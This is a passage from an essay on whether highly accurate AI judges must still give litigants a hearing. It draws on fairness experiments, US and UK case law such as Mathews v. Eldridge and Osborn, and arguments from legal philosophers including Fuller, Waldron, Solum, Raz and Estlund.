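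People also valued a hearing before an algorithm. In the second study, participants rated an AI judge that offered both a hearing and an understandable decision about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this algorithmic offsetting. Such an AI judge would be useful where human judges decide from paperwork without explaining themselves clearly. However, participants still rated an AI judge lower than a human who followed the same procedure.

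It is less certain whether a hearing raises an AI judge's rating as much as a human judge's. In the first study, a hearing raised the human judge's rating by 0.47 points and the AI judge's by 0.13. In the second, the increases were 0.36 and 0.23. Chen and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between these effects in either study. But the estimate was lower for the AI judge both times, so the effect may be somewhat weaker for AI judges.

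These hearings weren't fully adversarial. John could present his case, but the stories don't include him questioning the retailer or answering its argument. As with the 1990 experiment, the result supports letting people speak but doesn't show whether they also want to challenge the other side.

### Whether believed accuracy closes the gap

Chen and colleagues described both the human and the algorithmic judges as highly accurate. In the bail story, for instance, each could predict John's behaviour "to a very high degree of accuracy". Participants still thought the algorithm made more mistakes. Telling people that a system is accurate therefore does not make them believe it, at least without numbers or proof.

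This disbelief seems to account for a large part of the fairness gap. Chen and colleagues estimated how much of the gap in the second study was due to each of four beliefs about the judge:

- The judge decides accurately: 29.3%
- The judge considered all the relevant facts: 27.3%
- The judge understood John's perspective: 12.0%
- John felt he had a good opportunity to voice his arguments: 2.0%

The last figure means that people rated AI judges lower for some reason other than thinking John had less of a voice. It doesn't mean that voice is unimportant, since the hearing clearly raised fairness ratings. Chen and colleagues infer that the gap between human and AI judges could shrink or even reverse if algorithms proved more accurate, especially where there is a right answer to compare them with.

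That inference is plausible but uncertain. The experiment randomly assigned whether people read about a human or an algorithm, but not their beliefs about accuracy. Someone who dislikes the idea of an AI judge might call it both unfair and inaccurate, without either judgment causing the other. Chen and colleagues adjusted for trust in legal authorities, but they acknowledge that their estimates depend on strong assumptions they can't test.

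In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) found a different pattern. They asked 1,598 people in the United States about predictive policing, school admissions and refugee placement. The decision-maker was a human, a machine, or a human advised by a machine. Depending on the version, the advised human either always made a separate assessment or usually relied on the machine.

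| | Fairness (1–7) | Expected accuracy (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Human who always assesses the case, with machine advice | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| Human alone | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| Human who usually relies on the machine | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| Machine alone | 4.64 | 4.83 |

People rated the machine least fair, but they did not expect it to be significantly less accurate than the human. Controlling for expected accuracy barely changed the machine's disadvantage in fairness. Expected accuracy did help explain why people preferred a human with machine advice to a human alone.

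It is hard to say why the two papers disagree. John always lost in Chen and colleagues' stories, whereas Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants rated procedures without knowing how any case turned out. A bad outcome may make people wonder whether the judge made a mistake. The tasks also differed, and Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants came from an online labour market, where well-educated men were overrepresented. For now, it would be unwise to assume that proof of accuracy would remove the fairness gap.

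People don't always prefer human decision-makers. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach review a study in which students rated university admissions by an algorithm as fairer than admissions by a committee. In another, Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture suggesting that the local force had few Black officers. That fits the research on trust, because people with reason to distrust the human authority may welcome a machine.

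### When people see the results for themselves

A good test of the redundancy argument would show people a system's actual record and vary whether it held a hearing. None of these experiments does both, but Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, did show people the record. They gave 179 participants predictions about whether ten loan applicants would repay, and after each one told them whether the applicant had repaid. Half of the conditions attributed the predictions to a human credit analyst and half to a statistical model, with the same accuracy in both.

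Participants saw the model and the analyst each predict correctly six times out of ten. Afterwards, they still rated the model as less fair, less understandable and even less accurate than the analyst, and were less willing to let a bank use it. So a visible record does not guarantee that people will judge a machine and a human alike.

Participants' ratings of the model and the analyst did not differ significantly until they saw the first error, which is more encouraging for accurate machines. The gap then grew significantly when all the errors disadvantaged women, and participants rated a biased human similarly to an unbiased model.

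The study is too small to establish that a system with very few errors would avoid the penalty, since participants had seen only about two predictions on average before the first mistake. More importantly, participants learned from a neutral source whether each prediction was wrong, and a litigant has no such source. If the homeowner loses and is sure that she was right, she will think she has just seen an error, even if the system is never wrong.

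Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also mention experiments by Wang in which information about a procedure's accuracy affected how fair people thought it was. It is still unknown whether someone who has just lost $3,000 would find accuracy figures a good enough substitute for being heard.

### Giving reasons instead of a hearing

A court might get much of the benefit of a hearing by explaining its decisions better. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) asked 4,250 people in Germany to judge official decisions on three applications: an asylum seeker's request to move nearer his sister, a mother's request for a daycare place, and a student's application for a master's degree. Some participants read that the decision was fully automated, and others saw a human signature on it.

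The letters also gave different amounts of explanation. In the daycare story, the mother received one of the following:

- The refusal alone.
- The refusal and a statement that the office had followed the applicable regulations.
- The refusal and the general criteria for allocating places.
- The criteria and the cause of the refusal: the centres she had chosen were full.
- The criteria and what would have changed the result: she could have had a place if she had considered centres further away.

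People rated the last two kinds of letter fairest, because those letters explained the individual case. Giving the cause raised the rating of automated decisions by about 1.2 points on a seven-point scale, compared with about 0.8 points for human decisions. The gap in ratings between human and automated decisions was more than 0.47 points when the letter gave no reasons or only general ones. It fell to 0.17 points when the letter gave the cause and to 0.21 when it described what would have changed the result. In the refugee and university stories, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

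This increase is much larger than the 0.3 points that a hearing added in Chen and colleagues' studies. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the countries, stories and questions were different, but they suggest that people can get some of what they want from a procedure without speaking. A court with an AI judge could also provide an individual explanation to every loser at little expense.

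The homeowner's case is harder than the daycare case. She would have to accept that she ordered work she remembers refusing, whereas the mother can accept that the centres were full without changing what she believes about herself. An explanation that leaves out the homeowner's account of the tiles may confirm her suspicion that the judge overlooked it, and the judge can't answer an argument it never received. So in a factual dispute, the judge may need to hear from the parties before it can explain its decision well.

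### What vignettes cannot show about real litigants

The participants in these vignette studies had no case of their own. They read about John or the mother for a few minutes and answered some questions. They hadn't spent weeks collecting messages, and they had no memory of a conversation that the judge might contradict. Chen and colleagues had to ask whether participants thought *John* felt he had a good opportunity to speak, so participants were guessing at an imaginary person's feelings.

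Participants also didn't have to pay a judgment or decide whether to appeal, so a difference of 0.3 points on a fairness scale might mean many more voluntary payments or none. The stories about AI are also dated. Chen and colleagues ran their studies in 2020 and 2021, before most people had talked with a chatbot, and a computer that transcribed John's speech may have seemed a poor listener. People who now talk to AI systems regularly could rate such a hearing higher, or they could be more aware of the systems' mistakes.

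Evidence from real disputes is therefore valuable, though less controlled. Van den Bos, van der Velden and Lind studied several hundred cases in which Dutch officials telephoned citizens who had complained or were about to receive an unfavorable decision, to ask about the problem and discuss possible solutions. Citizens who felt that the official had been polite and let them voice their opinions were more satisfied with the outcome, had more confidence that both sides would keep to it, and trusted the government more. These links were strongest among citizens who thought the decision was bad for them.

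Defenders of hearings would hope for this result, since losers are the people whose acceptance is in doubt. But the calls were also a chance to solve the problem, so some citizens may have felt well treated because the official offered them something useful. The Dutch study can't fully separate this effect from the effect of being heard.

Grootelaar and Van den Bos (2018), in *How litigants in Dutch courtrooms come to trust judges*, studied people with cases before real judges. They argue that the link between perceived fairness and trust in the judge varies with the context and with what litigants stand to gain or lose. A court considering an AI judge therefore shouldn't assume that an average result applies equally to parking fines, evictions and unpaid bills.

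### When people accept a procedure that serves them badly

People can feel well treated by a procedure even when they aren't. Chen and colleagues raise the worry of "false consciousness", that people might believe an unfair AI judge is fair. They imagine a court whose long hearings never affect the outcome, or one that gives soothing but untrue explanations.

In Henning and Langenbach's experiment, a statement that the decision followed the applicable regulations raised fairness ratings by about 0.3 points for automated decisions and 0.4 for human ones. Such a statement gives the reader almost no information, since officials are always supposed to follow the regulations. A language model could write something far more persuasive, tailored to each losing party, without having considered the case any more carefully.

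Speaking can even leave people worse off. *Fairness and persuasion* reports an economics experiment in which an impartial decision-maker divided money among players. When one player could first state an opinion about the division, that player received significantly less than players who had no chance to speak. Decision-makers tended to follow moderate requests and ignore high ones, so asking could lower a player's share but seldom raised it much. The homeowner might likewise end up worse off if she offered to pay half when the judge was about to find that she owed nothing.

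If she left the hearing feeling respected, she might never discover the mistake. A court that measured success by satisfaction or by the number of appeals would count her case in favour of the procedure. Checking how often hearings change decisions wouldn't reliably show whether the judge was only pretending to listen, because a highly accurate judge rarely needs to change its mind. A better check would be test cases in which the decisive fact appears only in what one party says at the hearing. Hearing that party should change the decision of a judge that listens, but not of one that only appears to.

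## Whether a hearing is owed even if it would change nothing

Suppose the homeowner would have paid just as promptly, and been no more resentful about losing, if the court had never asked for her side. The research on fairness and compliance would then give the court no reason to hear her, but the court might still owe her a hearing. Whether it does is a question of normative legitimacy, that is, of whether an authority is entitled to decide, regardless of what anyone believes.

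Judges have long dealt with a practical version of this question, because officials who skip a hearing often argue afterwards that it would have changed nothing.

### The three factors of Mathews v. Eldridge

A worker named Eldridge had received U.S. disability benefits since 1968. In 1972, a state agency sent him a questionnaire, collected reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him by letter that his disability seemed to have ended. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence. The agency stopped his benefits. He could have had a hearing afterwards, but he argued that the Constitution entitled him to one first.

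The US Supreme Court, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), ruled against him. To decide how much procedure the government owes someone, it weighed three factors:

1. What the person stands to lose.
2. The risk that the existing procedure will take it away by mistake, and how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk.
3. The government's interest, including the cost of the safeguards.

The Court gave no formula, but a simplified version shows what happens as judges improve. A hearing is worth its cost when

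loss from a wrong decision × reduction in the risk of error > cost of the hearing

Suppose $3,000 is at stake and a hearing costs $40. If hearings cut the error rate from 10% to 5%, each one prevents $150 of wrongful loss on average. If a better judge errs only 1% of the time and hearings cut that to 0.5%, they still halve the errors, but each one prevents only $15 of loss on average and is no longer worth holding.

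A hearing can still be worth its cost when the decision-maker is highly accurate. For a family that could lose a $200,000 house, the same half-point reduction in the chance of error is worth $1,000. AI could also make hearings cheaper. If a system can take and consider the homeowner's statement for $2, a benefit of $15 is enough to justify the hearing.

The result also depends on whether the court considers the risk of error in most cases or in unusual ones. The Supreme Court looked at the risk in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions", which favours a judge who is accurate on average and does little for a litigant whose case is unusual. The average error rate was also disputed. Claimants who appealed to a hearing won 58.6% of the time, but the government calculated that these hearings reversed only 3.3% of all decisions to deny benefits. The Court treated such figures as relevant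 but not decisive.

Justice Brennan, dissenting, thought the majority had underestimated the first factor. After the benefits stopped, Eldridge lost his home to foreclosure and his furniture to repossession, and the whole family had to sleep in one bed.

In *Mathews*, the Court used the three factors only to decide when Eldridge would get a full hearing. The majority repeated that the government must give people some kind of hearing before it *finally* takes their property. A court that used the test to deny the homeowner any hearing would go further than *Mathews* did.

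### One dollar for a missing hearing

In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), the US Supreme Court considered what damages are owed for denying someone a hearing if the decision was right. A Chicago principal saw Jarius Piphus, a high-school freshman, pass an irregularly shaped cigarette to another student, and thought he smelled marijuana. The school gave Piphus the usual 20-day suspension. He denied the charge, but school officials met his family only to explain the suspension, not to find out whether he was guilty. The case also involved Silas Brisco, a sixth-grader whose school suspended him for refusing to remove an earring that the principal associated with gangs.

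The Court called the right to a fair procedure "absolute", meaning that it does not depend on whether the person would have won. Even if the suspensions were justified, each student could recover damages of up to one dollar. To recover more, he would have to prove that the lack of a hearing had harmed him, for example by causing distress that the suspension alone would not have caused.

An absolute rule makes sense even if the only purpose of a hearing is to avoid mistakes, so this decision gives less support than it first seems to the view that hearings matter for their own sake. A principal can't know in advance which students are innocent. If schools could skip hearings for the guilty, they would skip them whenever they felt sure. The Court wrote that procedural rules protect people from "mistaken or unjustified" losses, not from losses as such. This case for the rule is weaker when the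 decision-maker has very good reason to feel sure.

### Open-and-shut cases in English law

English judges have been more willing to say that a hearing has other purposes. *John v. Rees and Others* (1968), a Chancery Division case, arose after a national political party suspended the activities of a local association. Mr Justice Megarry defended holding a hearing even when the result seems obvious. He wrote that the law is full of "open and shut cases which, somehow, were not", and that people resent a decision they had no chance to influence.

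Megarry's first point depends on the judge being fallible. Lord Hoffmann, a senior judge, later replied that most lawyers have heard of such surprises but also know how rare they are. He observed that when evidence looks irrefutable to an experienced tribunal, usually nobody refutes it. Such surprises would be rarer still with a highly accurate judge.

Hoffmann was writing about AF, whose freedom the government had restricted because it suspected him of involvement in terrorism. The government's case rested on secret evidence. Security-cleared lawyers could challenge this evidence for AF, but he never learned enough about it to give them an answer to it. Earlier, in the High Court's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2008), Mr Justice Stanley Burnton had to decide whether this was fair if no answer AF gave could have succeeded.

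The judge found, on a narrow basis, that a fair procedure would have made no difference in AF's case, but he still held that the procedure used was unfair. He reasoned that excusing it because AF had no answer would confuse procedure with substance, since "a guilty man is entitled to a fair trial". He left open whether a decision should stand when an unfair procedure has made no difference to it.

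When the case reached the House of Lords in 2009, a European ruling obliged the judges to side with AF. Lord Phillips accepted that some secret evidence is so strong that no answer could overcome it. He still saw good reasons for a firm rule that people must know the case against them, because judges cannot always tell whether evidence that looks unanswerable really is, and because the public should not have to take justice on trust. Lord Hoffmann agreed with the result only because the European ruling bound him. He thought a procedure could be fair even if it left someone feeling wronged, as long as disclosure was highly unlikely to change the decision.

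The UK Supreme Court returned to the purpose of hearings in *Osborn v Parole Board* (2013). Three prisoners had asked to put their cases to the Parole Board in person, but the board had decided from the papers. It rarely held hearings for prisoners serving fixed-length sentences who had been released and then recalled to custody. In 2009–10, it sent only 145 of 12,388 such cases to an oral hearing. The lower courts had concentrated on whether a hearing would help the board decide.

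Lord Reed gave three reasons for holding hearings. Hearings lead to better decisions. They show respect for people whose rights are at stake, who should be able to take part if they have something relevant to say. They also support the rule of law, because officials who must listen are more likely to act within the law. The first and third reasons are partly about getting decisions right, but the second is not.

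Reed illustrated respect with an old legal story about a judge who never makes a mistake. In Genesis, God asks Adam whether he has eaten the forbidden fruit, although God already knows. An eighteenth-century judge took this to mean that even God would not pass sentence without hearing the defence. If the story is right, perfect accuracy does not remove the duty to listen. But as Hoffmann had pointed out, God gave up nothing by asking. We can't learn from the story what a judge owes Adam if asking him makes everyone else in the queue wait longer.

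After *Osborn*, the Parole Board told staff in its *Practice Guidance for Referring Cases to Oral Hearings* (2013) that they could no longer refuse a hearing on the ground that it would have "no material effect on the outcome", and had to consider only what would be fair to the prisoner.

### A statute about hearings that make no difference

Parliament moved in the opposite direction with the *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015*, which added section 31(2A) to the Senior Courts Act 1981. When someone asks the High Court to review a public body's decision, the court must now refuse a remedy if it is "highly likely" that the outcome for the applicant would not have been substantially different had the body acted lawfully. The only exception is for reasons of "exceptional public interest".

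In *Coulthard* (2025), for example, which reached the Court of Appeal, the government had banned a type of dog, the XL Bully, without properly considering how the ban might affect groups such as disabled people. Months later, it produced a thorough assessment and kept the ban. A High Court judge found that the government had broken the law but refused a remedy, because proper consideration at the start would very probably have led to the same ban.

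Judges have set limits on this reasoning. Ms Hippolyte, a national of St Lucia, applied to stay in Britain under a scheme for Commonwealth families with long-standing ties to the country. The Home Office refused because she had travelled abroad too often, and never considered making an exception. The High Court denied her relief because it thought the Home Office would have refused her anyway. *Substantially Different?* (2026), on the UK Human Rights Blog, explains that the Court of Appeal overturned that ruling because there was no evidence of what the Home Secretary would have done. Judges may not put themselves in the official's place and guess. Jackson writes in *The "highly likely" test under s.31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act* that this was the first time an appeal court had reversed a refusal of relief under that section.

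An accurate AI decision-maker could make such evidence easy to get, because a court could rerun its decision with the missing argument included, which nobody can do with the Home Secretary's decision. If hearings changed only 6 in 1,000 of the system's decisions, an agency might also argue that in almost every case the result was "highly likely" to be the same. People would keep their right to be heard but seldom get a remedy when an agency ignored it.

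But before a rerun, the court must find out what the applicant would have said, and the obvious way is to ask her. Properly testing whether a hearing would have mattered therefore means giving her most of a hearing.

Section 31(2A) and *Carey* are more similar than they seem. Under both, a court can declare that an official acted unlawfully and then award little or nothing because the result was right. Neither establishes that the official was free to skip the procedure.

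### Four arguments that do not depend on accuracy

#### Fuller on taking part

Fuller's 1958 defence of advocacy relied on the danger of judging too soon. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), he gave a different argument, based on how people participate. They take part in elections by voting, in contracts by negotiating, and in adjudication by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments for a decision in their favour.

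1. A process is adjudication only if the people it affects can take part in this way.
2. A judge who decides without hearing their proofs and arguments does not let them take part.

Conclusion: such a judge is not adjudicating, however accurate the decision.

A defender of accuracy could accept all of this. The homeowner may not mind whether the AI system "adjudicates", as long as it gets the answer right. Fuller's definition creates a duty only if we add that the state owes her adjudication before it makes her pay. Fuller did not think adjudication suited every decision, such as how to divide a collection of paintings between two museums, where the best place for each picture depends on where all the others go. The kitchen dispute is much better suited to adjudication, but that alone doesn't prove she has a right to it.

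#### Mashaw on dignity

In 1976, the administrative-law scholar Jerry Mashaw criticised *Mathews* for leaving out dignity, equality and tradition. He developed the first of these in *Administrative Due Process* (1981). A simple version of the argument is:

1. The state should not undermine people's self-respect.
2. Deciding someone's case through a process that she can't take part in or understand undermines her self-respect, even if the decision is correct.

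Conclusion: the state should let her take part, and should make the process understandable, even when this will not improve the decision.

Defenders of accuracy would deny the second premise. They might say that a machine that marks a multiple-choice exam doesn't insult the students, because it treats them all alike and marks them correctly. But the students took part by choosing their answers. The homeowner wrote her messages to arrange building work, and nobody has asked her what they meant.

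The comparison does show that a lack of participation isn't always degrading. A taxpayer who receives a correct automatic refund has no obvious complaint. Mashaw's argument is most convincing when the decision-maker accuses someone or rejects her account of what she did. It also supports giving reasons at least as strongly as it supports a hearing, since a person can be heard and still not know why she lost.

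#### Waldron on people who can explain themselves

Lord Reed took his account of respect partly from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. In *How Law Protects Dignity* (2012), Waldron contrasts applying a rule to a person with deciding what to do about "a rabid animal or a dilapidated house". Unlike a house, a person usually has reasons for what she did and an opinion about what the rules required.

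1. Law governs people who can understand rules and explain their own conduct.
2. Respecting someone of this kind means paying attention to her point of view before applying a rule to her.
3. Paying attention to her point of view requires giving her a chance to express it.

Conclusion: the court should hear her even if it already knows the right answer.

The third step is the most open to attack. A powerful AI system might represent the homeowner better than she could represent herself. It might work out her point of view from the file, including arguments she would not have thought of, and give each one its proper weight.

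That reply has some force, but predicting what someone would say is different from letting her say it. If a man correctly predicts that his wife would agree to move abroad and accepts a job there without asking her, he has still wronged her. The analogy is imperfect because the wife has a right to share in that decision, whereas the homeowner does not get to share in the verdict. But it shows that correctly predicting someone's answer is not always a substitute for asking her.

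Waldron also argues in *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure* (2011) that a fair legal process lets people argue about what the law means as well as about the facts. If a case depends on an unsettled phrase such as "work reasonably required", the homeowner's argument may help create the answer, so the judge can't know it before hearing her.

#### Solum on judgments that bind people wrongly

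Solum's argument in *Procedural Justice* is more about authority than respect. Courts sometimes make mistakes, and once the appeals are over, the loser must obey even a mistaken judgment. Solum asks why someone should accept a judgment that she believes, or even knows, to be wrong.

1. No procedure avoids every mistake, and final judgments bind people even when they are mistaken.
2. A mistaken judgment has legitimate authority over someone only if she had a fair chance to take part in the process.
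3. Nobody can identify in advance which judgments will be mistaken.

Conclusion: a court must offer everyone a chance to take part.

This argument still holds when the judge is 99% accurate, because one litigant in a hundred has to obey a wrong decision. Its first premise would be false only if the judge were perfect.

A defender of accuracy would do better to deny the second premise. Suppose human judges who hold hearings decide 10% of cases wrongly, and an AI system that holds none decides 1% wrongly. Someone who did not yet know which side of a dispute she would be on would choose the AI system. If she later loses a case she should have won, the court can reply that she faced a much smaller risk of this than she would have with human judges, and that everyone faced the same risk.

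This is a good reason to prefer the AI system to the human judges, but a weaker reason to leave out the hearing, because the same person could choose the AI system with a hearing. If the hearing costs $2 and might save her from a wrong $3,000 judgment, she would probably want it. The reply works only where hearings are expensive or make the system less accurate.

### Arguments that a correct decision is enough

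In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues that authority is normally justified as a service. An authority has a claim to your obedience if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following its directions than by following your own judgment. A doctor's instructions about medicine are a simple example.

By this argument, the AI system in the kitchen case has authority over the homeowner. She already has a reason to pay whatever she owes, but with $3,000 at stake she is a poor judge of the amount, and the system is an excellent one. She is therefore more likely to pay the right amount if she follows its decision. The argument requires a hearing only if one would help the system decide correctly. In a 1977 essay, Raz included a fair hearing among the requirements of the rule of law, but his reason was that hearings are essential to applying the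 law correctly.

Raz's test is awkward for a court, however, because it depends on whether a particular person would do better by following the authority on a particular matter. A homeowner who clearly remembers refusing the rewiring may know more about that than the AI system does. If she does, the system's general accuracy wouldn't give it authority over her on that question. She might still have reason to obey, because disputes have to end somehow, but that reason applies equally to a less accurate court.

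Raz also allows that on some matters, deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Choosing a spouse is a plausible example. This does little to show that the homeowner is owed a hearing, because a hearing would not let her decide the dispute.

In *The Value of Accuracy in Adjudication* (1994), the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow argues that more accurate courts are valuable largely because they improve people's behaviour. A contractor is less likely to do work the customer didn't order if he expects courts to notice. On this account, more accuracy is worth paying for only while such benefits exceed the cost. A hearing that changes no decisions gives the contractor no new reason to behave well, so it would seem to be a waste of money.

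But Kaplow does not treat accuracy as valuable in itself either. If neither party could have predicted the exact damage when the work began, calculating it exactly may not improve their incentives. In *Fairness versus Welfare* (2002), Kaplow and Steven Shavell argue that policy should depend only on people's well-being, which can include satisfying a taste for fairness. If the homeowner would pay $50 to be heard and the hearing costs $40, their approach favours holding it. They reject a duty to hold hearings that leave everyone worse off.

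Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, explains that legal systems came to rely on procedure because judges usually can't tell whether an expert agency has reached the right answer. Judges instead check whether the agency kept records, gave reasons and followed the required steps. These requirements accumulate, and a recent change to one number in the U.S. limit on fine particles in the air took three years and involved 700,000 public comments. Caputo suggests that AI may eventually let courts check the substance of decisions directly, though he regards this as more speculative than his other proposals.

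If a hearing is only a substitute for checking the answer, a reliable check would make it unnecessary. A reliable check would indeed make some procedures unnecessary, such as lengthy paperwork that nobody reads. But this argument doesn't refute Waldron or Solum, because their reasons for hearing the homeowner don't depend on our lacking a better way to check the judge.

### Whether expertise gives a right to rule

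Even an expert may lack the authority to make other people obey. The political philosopher David Estlund puts the objection this way in *Democratic Authority* (2008): "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" For example, knowing what you should eat does not entitle a nutritionist to throw out your food.

Estlund accepts that some people judge political questions better than others, and he thinks a procedure's tendency to reach good decisions is part of what gives it authority. A coin toss is fair, but it would be a bad way to decide a criminal trial. He also requires that the justification for someone's power be acceptable to every reasonable point of view. People can reasonably disagree about who the experts are, so a claim to superior wisdom usually fails this test.

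John Danaher extends the worry to computers in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). His argument can be put in three steps:

1. Legitimate public decisions must allow people to participate in them and understand them.
2. Relying on algorithms can make decisions better while making participation and understanding harder.
3. People will be tempted to accept this loss because the results are good.

Conclusion: public decisions may lose legitimacy even as they improve.

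A defender of the AI court could reply that an elected legislature could choose the system by an ordinary vote, so its power would not rest on expertise alone. Human judges get their authority in much the same way, and few litigants had any say in who they are. Estlund's objection would then apply only if the legislature had no acceptable reason for its choice. The defender could also reply that a claim to accuracy on a narrow question with a checkable answer, such as which state's damages cap applies, is easier for everyone to accept than a general claim to wisdom.

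Danaher's worry remains if nobody can understand the decisions. Even if people voted to adopt the system, the homeowner still wouldn't know why she lost. But this is a reason to make the decisions understandable and give people some way to take part, and the court can do both without becoming less accurate.

### When nothing she says could matter

Suppose there is a clear recording of the homeowner saying, "Yes, do the rewiring, and I'll pay the $3,000." She admits that the recording is genuine, and the contract is unambiguous. The court tells her, truthfully, that nothing she could say would change the decision. Does it still owe her a chance to speak?

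If accuracy is all that matters, the decision-maker owes nothing further to a party whose hearing would change nothing. Fuller's argument also helps her little, since she could present arguments but they could not affect the result. Solum's reason for a hearing was that nobody could tell which judgments were wrong, so it does not apply when somebody can.

She has a better claim to a hearing on grounds of respect. She may want to explain that she lost her job after the work began, or that the contractor was rude to her daughter. Neither changes what she owes, but she may reasonably object to a public record that describes her simply as someone who refused to pay. The explanation could also affect other matters, such as whether she may pay in instalments. Courts often call a hearing pointless when they mean only that it would not change who wins.

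Without even those possibilities, a hearing still has some value, but not much. It seems reasonable to give her a few minutes to respond, and a short answer to what she says, in order to treat her as a person who can explain herself, but not to hold a two-day trial. The court should also be honest with her about what the hearing can achieve, because pretending it can achieve more makes people feel worse.

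Real judges can rarely promise that a hearing would change nothing. Even a decision-maker who is right 99% of the time can't truthfully say this to every losing party. If 10,000 losing parties were told this, and 1% of those decisions were wrong, 100 people would hear something false about their own case when speaking up might have helped them most.

### When a hearing delays a correct award

A hearing can also hurt someone who deserves to win. In Eldridge's time, people who lost their benefits waited more than a year for a decision after a hearing. The Supreme Court also noted that the cost of extra procedure may "come out of the pockets of the deserving".

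Suppose 1,000 people appeal against the loss of a benefit worth $250 a week, and 300 of them are entitled to it. The office can hear 20 appeals a week, so the last person waits 50 weeks and the average wait is about 25. Together, the 300 go without roughly $1.9 million while they wait. An AI system could decide all 1,000 appeals in a day and get 99% of them right. Someone who insisted on hearings for everyone would have to explain to those 300 people why they should wait months for money they are owed.

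The office does not have to choose between the two. It could pay at once everybody the system finds entitled, and hold hearings only for those it would refuse:

| | Entitled | Not entitled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid immediately | 297 | 7 | 304 |
| Offered a hearing | 3 | 693 | 696 |

The hearings would take about 35 weeks instead of 50. The three people the system wrongly refused could still be heard, and 297 others would not have to wait, but the office would pay seven people by mistake.

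None of the four arguments for a hearing counts against this arrangement. A claimant who wins does not have to obey a mistaken judgment, and nobody has rejected her account of herself. She could also waive her hearing, since it exists mainly for her benefit.

The kitchen case is harder because both parties are private citizens. If the contractor did what the homeowner asked, her hearing delays the $3,000 she owes him, and he cannot avoid the delay by giving up his own hearing. The court could make her pay first and refund her if she wins. This was roughly the solution in *Mathews*, where a hearing followed the loss of benefits and successful claimants received back payments. That works for someone with savings, but it did not work well for Eldridge, because a later payment could not make up for the time his family spent sleeping in one bed.

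A short written hearing would usually be better. If the homeowner has three days to respond to the contractor's evidence, the contractor loses very little. The strongest arguments for hearing her require only that she can make her case and get an answer, which a short process allows.

### Three separate rights

Arguments for hearings are often presented as arguments for courts as they now exist, with opposing lawyers and a human on the bench. That runs together three rights:

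- **The right to be heard:** to know the case against you, respond to it, and have the decision-maker consider your response.
- **The right to adversarial combat:** to control the evidence on your side, through a lawyer if you wish, and to attack your opponent's case before a judge who mostly listens.
- **The right to a human judge:** to have a person, not a machine, make the decision.

The arguments from respect and authority support the right to be heard much more than they support a contest between opposing sides. Eldridge could have brought a lawyer to his later hearing, but the government would not have sent one to oppose him, and the Supreme Court did not regard that as a defect. Peluso Lopes (2025) points out in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI* that the right to a fair trial in international human-rights treaties favours neither adversarial nor inquisitorial systems. In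 European human-rights law, "adversarial proceedings" mainly means that each party must be able to see and comment on the material before the judge, which an inquisitorial court can allow.

An adversarial process may even conflict with dignity. A hostile cross-examination can humiliate a truthful witness, and a homeowner with no lawyer may feel less respected after an hour arguing against a professional than after a patient conversation with a neutral questioner. The best reasons for an adversarial process are still that it helps establish facts and catch errors, so greater accuracy does weaken the case for a right to one.

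The right to a human judge needs its own defence. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the law professor Eugene Volokh argues that we should evaluate an AI judge by its written opinions, regardless of how it produced them. He proposes a contest in which a computer and several human judges write opinions on the same cases, and an expert panel evaluates them without knowing who wrote which. If the computer's opinions are at least as persuasive as the average human judge's, he thinks we should in principle be willing to let it decide cases.

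Volokh's test measures persuasiveness because experts often disagree about which result is correct. That makes it useful for unsettled cases where accuracy is hard to define, but a skilled writer can defend a bad decision persuasively. His proposal also keeps the right to be heard, because the computer would read the parties' arguments before deciding. Someone could therefore accept everything he says and still insist that the homeowner be heard.

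Waldron's argument may require a human decision-maker if only a human can pay attention to another person's point of view. A machine could consider every word the homeowner wrote without anyone having listened to her. But people who write to a large government office may never have a human's full attention either, and we can still ask whether the office treated them with respect. If respect can come from how an institution arranges its decisions, a court could show it by building a system that asks for the homeowner's account, responds to it, and changes its decision when she is right. Someone who thinks respect can exist only between two minds will not accept this, however accurate the system becomes.

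In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq examines four possible grounds for a right to a human decision: that humans decide more accurately across the population, that people have an interest in participating and receiving reasons, that machine decisions are not properly reasoned or individual, and that they harm third parties. He concludes that none justifies a general right. Human officials also make errors, act on reasons they can't explain, and give people little chance to take part.

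Huq instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. The right would cover due process, privacy and discrimination as well as calibrated confidence scores. It could be more useful to the homeowner than a human judge who was wrong more often, since she could demand evidence of how the system performs on disputes like hers. But a system could be well calibrated and still decide her case without giving her a chance to present her side, so due process in machine decisions would have to include the right to be heard.

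## How challenges find errors that a high average conceals

People can also take part in a decision after it is made, by challenging it. Suppose the AI system has heard the homeowner, found for the contractor and ordered her to pay the $3,000. According to the court's figures, the system decides 98% of cases correctly. She is certain that it decided hers wrongly, and she asks for someone to review the decision.

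People who challenge decisions often know which ones are wrong. The homeowner, for example, was in her kitchen when the contractor asked about the wiring. If a very accurate court instead picked cases for review at random, and its reviewers were right less often than the system, they would introduce more errors than they corrected. That risk is less of a reason to refuse review when the cases come from people in the homeowner's position.

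### How a less accurate reviewer can help

Suppose the system makes 100,000 decisions a year and 2,000 of them are wrong. Half of the people with wrong decisions challenge them, and 5% of the people with correct decisions also do so because they misremember, hope to get lucky or want more time to pay. That makes 1,000 challenges to wrong decisions and 4,900 to correct ones, for a total of 5,900 reviews.

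A reviewer who is right 95% of the time corrects 950 of the wrong decisions and overturns 245 of the right ones. The number of wrong decisions falls from 2,000 to 1,295, even though the reviewer is less accurate than the system.

In 5,900 random cases, only 118 decisions would be wrong. The same reviewer would correct about 112 of them but change about 289 right decisions to wrong ones, a net increase of 177 errors.

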